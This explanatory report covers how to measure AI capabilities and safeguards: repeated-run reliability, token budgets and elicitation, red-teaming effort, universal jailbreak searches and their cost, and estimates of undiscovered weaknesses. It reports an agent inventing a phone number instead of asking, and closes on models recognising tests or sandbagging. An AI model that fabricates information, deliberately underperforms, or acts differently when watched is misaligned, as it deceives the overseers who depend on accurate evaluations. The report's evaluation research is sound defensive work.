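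The forecasts hold only if later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and users don't adapt to the model's replies, but attackers do adapt. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular models process billions of requests a day. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, which would magnify a small error in the slope of the line. A developer could reasonably decide to fix a model before release because of a bad forecast, but a good forecast is weaker evidence because it depends on the line staying straight far beyond the range the researchers checked.

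### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* for the chance that all k succeed. The first measure suits cases where one success is enough, such as someone running an agent 20 times to get a working cyberattack. The second suits cases where every run must succeed, such as a shop that lets an agent issue refunds. If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at a task and the runs are independent, pass@8 is 99.9 per cent and pass^8 is 1.7 per cent.

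*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k runs, along with a customer-service test. On the test's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in a single run and about 25 per cent of the time in all eight runs. That 25 per cent is far above the 1.7 per cent that independence would predict, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks, and solved each of the others 47 per cent of the time, would average 60 per cent on one run and 25 per cent over eight. If GPT-4o had solved the same 60 per cent of tasks every time, its pass^8 would have stayed at 60 per cent. The real figure lies between 1.7 and 60 per cent, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others, though people often cite the drop as evidence of how erratic agents are.

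Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked the final state of the company's records, so an agent failed if it made a wrong change or an extra one. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of single runs, and its pass^20 was 47.5 per cent. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), succeeded on 57.4 per cent of single runs, and its pass^20 was 17.6 per cent. The difference between the two models was about 9 percentage points on single runs and about 30 on pass^20.

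Kimi-K3 also solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once. That would be the more relevant figure if the tasks were steps in a cyberattack, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. Twenty attempts are less useful to a novice who can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one.

Testers can estimate pass^k without running separate batches of k. If a task succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs (*WRIT*, 2026). For k = 2, six successes in eight runs give 15/28, or 54 per cent. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's observed success rate to the power of 20. This scores a task with 19 successes in 20 runs as 0.36 instead of zero, so their pass^20 figures are somewhat generous.

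An average over tasks can also hide changes that cancel out. A new version of an agent may become dependable at one task and erratic at another while its pass^k stays the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task. Running one $40,000 set of agent tests eight times would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

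### Measuring an agent's reliability

Repeated runs can show more than whether an agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability in four groups, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. It applies them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

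| Property | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Results vary from run to run in all models, and smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Robustness | Reworded tasks, made tools fail at random or changed data formats, then compared success rates | Most models cope with broken tools and new formats, but rewording still hurts many |
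| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then checked its answer | Newer models judge their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they haven't become better at telling which answers are wrong |
| Safety | Had another AI model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent could still have a good average.

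Their measure of consistent results needs careful reading. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. That follows from the aim of separating reliability from ability, so a high score means little unless the success rate stands beside it. Five runs are also few. An agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, simply because five runs can't split evenly. (An early preprint also contained a mistake in this calculation, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.)

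The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and its safety ratings depend on another model's judgement. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use. With only 26 airline tasks, even five runs of each leave a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a success rate near 50 per cent, if task difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example. A difference of a few points between two models on those tasks could easily be luck.

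## How does the effort spent on drawing out a model's ability change the result?

The invented model M scored 24 per cent on its virology questions with plain prompts and 38 per cent with a scaffold and a larger token allowance. With more questions, the company could have narrowed the error bars around both figures, but it still wouldn't have known whether another month's work could raise the score to 45. Costa treats a score as the combined result of the model, the version of the test, the method of running it, the scoring procedure and the computing budget. If testers vary the budget and hold the rest constant, they get a *capability curve*, which plots the score against the effort spent.

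A single score is one point on that curve. The last score is a fair estimate of what the testers' method can get from the model if the curve has flattened by the time they stop, but only a lower bound if it is still rising. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent with a million tokens per task and gains three points each time the tokens double. It reaches M's threshold of 35 after five doublings, at 32 million tokens, but a company that stopped at one million would think the model was well below the threshold.

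The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could do with the best available methods. A model may also hold back on purpose, and a larger budget doesn't fix that. The easiest kind of effort to vary is *test-time compute*, the amount of computation a model is allowed to use on a task during a test.

### What larger token budgets revealed

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured capability curves on five benchmarks for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. It also reused its results from two sets of hacking tasks, which covered a partly different group of models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the work, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

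Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions, with one simple scaffold and between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt. When an agent's history grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, agents could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. The researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task and counted the attempt as a failure at every smaller budget, so one long attempt shows the outcome at every budget up to its limit.

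On AISI's suite of short hacking exercises, agents' success rate rose steadily with their token budget. Agents solved five or six of the roughly 70 tasks (about 8 per cent) only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. That is a small share, but hard tasks are the most likely to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Until November 2025, a larger budget rarely changed results, because many agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

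The larger budget had very different effects on the other benchmarks. The table compares the budget testers usually allow (the top of the usual range for the two software benchmarks) with the study's larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
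| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics gain is based on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two extra problems solved. AISI's summary also reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks. This figure differs from the table because it covers the step from 1 to 10 million tokens, whereas the table starts from the largest token budgets already in use. Testing software skills with only a million tokens therefore still misses much of what a model can do.

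On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing about 600 times as many made almost no difference. According to AISI, extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and medical advice offers no such check. McFadyen and colleagues add that their scaffold or the AI model that graded the answers could also have caused the flat curve.

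### Why fixed budgets cut off the hardest tasks first

AISI also compared the tokens that agents need with the time that skilled people need. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

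AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers are a loose guide at best, because they rise much faster than the fitted power laws predict. The fit itself may understate how steeply token use rises with task length, because tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed could not be among the successes.

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off long ones. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget. Some projects need far more tokens. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from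 Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

The token cap also affects estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. One recent model had an 80 per cent time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, AISI's estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so unless longer tasks have been added since, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation and should be treated with caution.

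Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a small cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.8 months to 3 months. A government that planned its defences around the slower figure would have less time than it expected. Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

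### Scaffolds, tools and feedback

A better scaffold can greatly raise a model's score, as the Naptime project's did for GPT-4 Turbo on hacking tests. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear difference when it used much more elaborate software. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models, with its own general-purpose scaffolds, one of which simply lets the model act, see the result and act again.

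METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Claude Code's performance had not clearly levelled off as it used more tokens, so METR raised its budget from 8 to 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

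One reason may be that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR tested only two models and thought that modest changes to the prompts might have helped. Its result and Naptime's are compatible if most of the benefit comes from giving a model a competent scaffold, and refining that scaffold adds little, at least on tasks like METR's.

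Tools can greatly improve results on particular tasks. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, gives agents a frozen collection of earlier documents to search. On one family of questions, accuracy rose from near zero without tools to about two-thirds with them. Allowing agents more messages, up to 50, also helped most models, although the gains tended to level off sooner for OpenAI's models.

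Feedback on submitted answers can change a model's score, though it is easy to overlook as a detail of scoring. In the AISI study, some agents were told after each submission whether it was correct, while others were told only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, and a user without an answer key wouldn't know which one to trust.

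Neither AISI nor METR retrained the models in these experiments. Their curves can't show what someone with stolen weights might gain from further training, so a company worried about theft has to test that separately.

### When a longer run stops paying

A model that stops improving during one long run may not have reached its limit, because a fresh start might do better. Liu, Mang and colleagues tested this in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), using 14 problems that have no known best solution, such as packing shapes or speeding up code. They gave four agents five sessions on each problem, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Since the problems use different scales, they compared solutions in pairs and converted the wins into Elo ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

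The ratings provide a yardstick. Suppose one tester keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds in favour of the first tester are n to m, which corresponds to a rating gap of

400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Making ten times as many fresh attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the problem. An agent that gains more than that from ten times the tokens is benefiting from its earlier work, but one that gains less would do better to start again.

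Several agents beat the yardstick at small budgets, but all four were below it at the largest budgets, even though their solutions were still improving. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Better solutions than the agents' were also possible. On a programming contest problem, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

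McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, ten shorter attempts overtook one long attempt only when the total budget was near its maximum, between 5 and 30 million tokens. On FrontierMath, some of the newest models never benefited from splitting the budget. On HealthBench, where a longer run had made almost no difference, agents gave a good answer on 78 per cent of tasks, up from 50, when they made ten attempts and the researchers counted only the best, though achieving that gain in practice requires being able to identify the best answer.

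### Average performance and best-case performance

Most benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on average under fixed conditions. A rule-out claim concerns the best case, which is what the model can do when someone keeps small obstacles from stopping it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for *open-world evaluations*, which are aimed at the best case. An agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

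The CRUX project began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the paperwork than the programming: signing certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold suited to long tasks and web browsing, and gave it a Mac, the necessary accounts and broad permissions. Two dry runs, which stopped before submission, exposed faults in the set-up.

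The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, such as its block on automated clicks during two-factor authentication, or to a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by forgetting where it had stored some credentials. A benchmark that allowed no help might have recorded a complete failure at the authentication step and hidden the agent's ability to do nearly everything else.

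The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to repeatedly check whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed these checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The total is therefore a poor guide to what a second app would cost.

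The researchers also found behavior in the logs that a pass mark would have hidden. When the agent reached the phone number field on Apple's form, it made up a number instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

One success in one attempt shows that the agent can do the task, but it is little evidence of how often it would succeed, since even an agent with a 5 per cent success rate could succeed on its first try. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't rank models, and recommend reporting success rates at a given cost where possible. A failure would have been harder to interpret than the success, because a different scaffold or better-timed help might have changed the outcome. Open-world evaluations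 are therefore better at giving early warning of a capability than at ruling one out.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers have to stop somewhere, and the simplest rule is to stop when the curve flattens. AISI is working to define *minimum informative budgets*, which it would find by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues already use a numerical test for flatness. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

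(score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

A curve counts as flat if the gain is below 1 percentage point. By this test, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million.

The test is strict. A rate of 1 point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 500 are enough for a curve to count as rising. This strictness is useful for a rule-out claim, but testers should also report how fast the curve is rising, because a rate of 1 point requires a different response from a rate of 20. They should also try several fresh sessions before they treat a flat curve as the model's limit, as the experiments by Liu and colleagues show.

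Irregular proposes choosing the budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts with a small budget cap cost $100 and produce one success, a larger cap costs $800 and produces 20, and a still larger one costs $3,600 and produces 30. The cost per success falls from $100 to $40 and then rises to $120, because most of the last increase is spent on attempts that were already failing. A thrifty attacker would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. But a government that badly wanted one working attack would pay $120, so testing at that budget can still understate the danger.

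Testers can also match their effort to the attacker they are concerned about. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reading the high end of the curve for well-resourced attackers and the low end for poorer ones. For hacking, however, the difference in token budgets may be small. AISI's attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which almost any attacker could afford. (Testers spend much more in total because they need many tasks and repeated runs.) Attackers will also be able to afford larger budgets as prices fall, so a cap that matches an attacker's means this year may be too low next year.

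Each doubling of the budget brings a steady gain, so each further step up the curve takes twice the budget of the one before, and the top is expensive to reach. AISI is therefore developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. These forecasts depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the tested range, and outsiders can check them only if testers publish their budgets. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on their five main benchmarks, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and found no token limit in 42 of them.

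## How does red-teaming effort change what is found about safeguards?

M's company has now added monitoring and refusals, and its red team reports finding no way past them. That team could have been one employee working for an afternoon or twenty specialists working for two months. Nobody can interpret the result without knowing how many testers there were, how skilled they were, how long they worked, what attempts they made, and what access they had to the system.

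Red teams often look for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on most harmful requests in a field. It is harder to find than a way to get a single harmful answer, but more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it at every step of a project.

Red-teaming effort includes the access testers are given. To help AISI test its biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections so that they could probe others separately. Testers with this much help should find weaknesses faster than outsiders. The failures they find may therefore make the system look more exposed than it is, but if they search for a long time and find nothing, that is better evidence that the safeguards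 work than an equally long search by outsiders.

### How many attempts, and by how many people?

If every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000, and 95 per cent after 3,000. A team that stops after 100 attempts will therefore usually find no failure in a system that a patient attacker can expect to break.

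One person tends to try variations on a few ideas, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose one tester in ten knows an approach that works on 1 per cent of attempts, and the other nine have no chance of success. The average success rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the result of 3,000 attempts now depends on how many people make them.

| Testers, picked at random | Attempts each | Chance of at least one success |
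|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 300 | 63% |
| 30 | 100 | 86% |
| 300 | 10 | 94% |

The chance of success can also change during the search. It rises as testers learn from the model's replies and falls when the developer blocks accounts or patches weaknesses.

Evidence from ordinary software agrees with the table. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Within one programme, researchers reached a twentieth find only about 28 per cent as often as they reached a tenth. Programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds. That second result is weaker than it looks because the data come from reward records, which apparently omit people who searched and found nothing. Popular programmes may also attract more people and have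 more flaws to find.

The rate at which people found flaws in bounty programmes fell as the programmes aged, roughly in proportion to time raised to the power −0.4. If that pattern continued, total finds would grow as time to the power 0.6, so running a programme for twice as long would add about 50 per cent to its finds. Part of the decline came from people leaving for newly launched programmes. A month with few finds can therefore mean that the flaws are running out, or only that people have stopped looking.

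In April 2026, OpenAI offered a $25,000 bounty for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A single prompt had to get answers to all five of the company's test questions without triggering moderation. The offer covered only a desktop coding tool, and testing ran for three months. Applicants needed experience in red teaming, security or biosecurity, which raises the average skill of testers but keeps out outsiders with unusual ideas.

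If nobody claims such a prize, the likeliest explanation is that a jailbreak costs skilled people more to find than the prize is worth to them. That inference requires enough of them to have tried, so a developer that cites an unclaimed prize should also publish the number of active participants and an estimate of their hours. Few companies give outsiders a formal way to report jailbreaks at all. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes. (Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.)

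### Estimating what remains undiscovered

When a red team does find failures, the pattern of repeats contains information about what it has missed. Suppose M's red team records 40 successful attacks and sorts them by the weakness they exploited. Fifteen of the 40 are the only one of their kind. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of findings:

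15 / 40 = 37.5 per cent

If you shuffle the 40 findings, the last one has a 15 in 40 chance of being new compared with the other 39, because only 15 findings appeared once. The next finding should have about the same chance of being new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014).

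A related estimate gives the number of kinds still missing. If f₁ kinds appeared once and f₂ appeared twice in n findings, it is

((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

If five of M's weaknesses appeared twice, the formula gives about 22 undiscovered kinds, which statisticians usually treat as a minimum. Both this estimate and the 37.5 per cent are rough because there are so few findings. A standard approximation gives a range of about 16 to 59 per cent for the latter.

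The 37.5 per cent is the chance that the next success reveals a new kind of weakness, not the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If the 40 successes took 4,000 attempts, the team can expect a new kind of weakness about 15 times in 4,000 attempts, or once in 270. That rate is a better guide to whether more searching is worthwhile.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to security testing, treating it like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, in which the number of species seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. Böhme spent a day running a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software, on a widely used image library. The library did not crash on any of about 125 million inputs. An estimate based on crashes would have been zero, which is plainly too confident, so Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the library's code.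 The fuzzer had exercised 95 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 8 in 10 million. The chance of a new crash could be no higher, since a crash would be a new path.

A red team with no successes could do something similar by classifying near misses, such as partial answers or requests that passed one layer of protection and failed at the next. If it keeps seeing new kinds of near miss, it has probably not finished exploring. A team with neither successes nor near misses can report only the upper bound for clean runs, about 3/n.

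A problem with the Good-Turing estimate in human red-teaming is that it depends on how finely testers divide findings into kinds. If they count every rewording as a new weakness, nearly every finding appears only once and the search looks as if it has barely begun. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the estimate to samples of model output, sorts them at two levels of detail for this or a similar reason. M's team could do the same to check whether its conclusion holds at both levels.

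The estimate also assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones. Böhme's fuzzer adapted to what it found, and the estimates still became more accurate as the runs grew longer. But a related forecast, made ten minutes into one run, was that the fuzzer would reach 71.7 per cent of the program's statements five minutes later, and it reached 83.3 per cent. Human testers can also exceed a forecast when someone has a new idea. Averaging over many random orderings of the findings smooths the curve, but *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* warns that it doesn't make the attempts independent.

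Bounties can distort the data this method needs. If a programme pays only the first person to report a flaw, later finders have little reason to report it, so flaws that many people found look as if only one person did. A developer that wants to use the estimate should at least log duplicate reports, and preferably pay something for them.

### How long experts have needed

AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes such gains to extra layers of protection and faster repair of weaknesses, but it had still found a universal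 jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Those times come from one test of each model. In 2024 the AI Security Institute noted that expert red teams usually test each scenario only once because of the labour involved. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in any hour, a single success after seven hours would be compatible with an average time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. On the same assumption, the gap between the two models is just large enough that luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true ratio could be far from 40. Testing with several experts working separately would give a much better estimate. If an expert runs out of time after, say, 40 hours, evaluators should record the result as "more than 40 hours" so that readers don't mistake an unfinished search for a pass.

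The time it takes to jailbreak a model in one field is also a poor guide to the time needed in another, because companies have concentrated their protections on a few kinds of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports that harmful requests outside those areas can take only about 10 minutes to jailbreak, far less than requests within them. The speaker also compares the latest models from different providers, giving times of roughly 30 minutes and five hours.

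More capable models aren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI also cautions that its testers measure whether the model complies, not whether its answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

### Human experts and automated search

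Automated red teaming can try far more combinations of attack components than people can, but most of those it tries may be poor. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study, compared the two approaches on four leading models. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a library of known components, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same library. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the test requests in one of five fields: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber security.

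| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok as the random ones, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. They were also more likely to work in several fields at once. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more successfully. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five fields, random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in nearly the same places (a rank correlation of 0.93). Low-effort automated search may therefore be enough to show where safeguards are weak, while expertise gives a better idea of how weak they are.

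The study doesn't show what people can do with full freedom, since the expert had to use the library and spread the attacks evenly over its main strategies. It also excluded any search that adapts to the model's replies. That matters for the two clean results, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. (The technique predates both of these models, whose developers may have responded to it.)

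To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per field, and only those that passed went on to 24 and then 72. The random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found on Grok and $278 on Gemini, for totals of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. These totals exclude the work of building the library and software. Human testers cost more per attempt, but they can notice failures that the software wasn't programmed to detect. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using red teams to discover risks, which testers can then measure more systematically.

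Automation also depends on an automatic grader. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the grader had missed 24 per cent of real jailbreaks, and 33 per cent in biology. If it missed a third of successes on every biology request, an attack that always worked would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the same process found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an earlier Grok model. Still, the study found none in biology on any of the four current models, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini that is weak evidence of safety. The result seems more reliable for Claude and GPT, because human checkers found no jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 responses from earlier versions of those two models.

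### If a long enough search always succeeds

An obvious objection to all this effort, given AISI's record, is that safeguard tests can't separate good protection from bad. If experts eventually break every system, a red team's result shows only whether it kept trying long enough.

The objection holds for yes-or-no results, which would have been the same for the AISI model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the one that took seven hours. But attackers have limited money, time and skill, so it matters how much of each a successful attack requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study, ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for Claude and GPT, with the caveat that this figure does not certify that they are safe.

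The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is calculated. The announcement gives $24 for Grok's cheapest field, cyber security, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. That counts every slight variation as a separate success, although an attacker needs to find only one jailbreak. If ten working attacks on one model are versions of a single trick, and ten on another are unrelated, the second model is easier to break because an attacker has ten separate chances of finding a weakness. When Timm and colleagues discounted near-duplicates and added the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, the figure for cyber security rose to $206. For an attacker who skips the cheap first screening, it rose to $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so these costs are better for comparing safeguards than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

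All of the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 bound also applies only to someone who searches the same way, and a better method could cost less.

A bigger limitation is that only the first attacker has to put in the full effort. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it, which is how AISI's expert broke the first model in 10 minutes. Developers should therefore measure how long repairs take as well as how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. Attackers can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough for their purpose, so strong safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for a few hundred dollars.

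Safeguards that only delay an attacker can still be useful. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models creates an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Safeguards can serve that purpose without being unbreakable, but the developer needs to know roughly how long they will delay an attacker.

### When a red team should stop

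The time since the last discovery can be a poor guide to when to stop testing, as Böhme's test of the image library shows. Twelve hours in, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, which looked like a reason to stop, but Böhme estimated that the next discovery was only about a minute and a half away. At 24 hours, the latest discovery was 31 seconds old, which looked like a reason to continue, but the fuzzer had already found an estimated 98 per cent of the paths it could reach. Six more days of running added only about two percentage points.

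A better stopping rule uses the rate at which new kinds of failure appear. M's company could decide in advance to continue until the estimated rate falls below one new kind in 5,000 attempts. After 20,000 attempts, that would mean fewer than four kinds had been seen only once. The company should also set a minimum effort based on the attacker in its threat scenario, because a team with few ideas can run out of them quickly and meet the first condition without testing thoroughly. Setting both conditions in advance makes it harder for a company to stop early to meet a launch date.

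Software can help with repetitive testing. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. It can save computing on a fixed set of tests, but it can't show whether someone outside the team would think of a test the set lacks.

For that reason, the company should bring in new testers before it accepts that there is little left to find. If three newcomers spend a week on M and find only known weaknesses, the low estimate becomes much more believable. If one of them finds something new on the first day, the old team had run out of ideas while weaknesses remained. When the company changes the safeguards in response, it has to start the count again because the earlier findings describe the previous version of the system.

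## Can a model that knows it is being tested spoil the result?

Even if M's company asks enough questions, allows enough tokens and brings in fresh testers, it can still get a misleading result if M recognises the test and acts differently because of it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Suppose the testers set up a fake office with an administrator's password that M could use without permission, and M doesn't use it. If M noticed that the office was fake, the company still doesn't know what M would do with a real customer's password. Evaluation awareness therefore mainly weakens claims that a model behaves well.

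*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, weakens claims that a model lacks an ability. If a model scored 20 per cent on virology questions by getting them wrong on purpose, another 1,000 questions would only shrink the margin of error around a misleading score. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* suggests that a model might do this because showing a dangerous ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says a person could also instruct a model to underperform.

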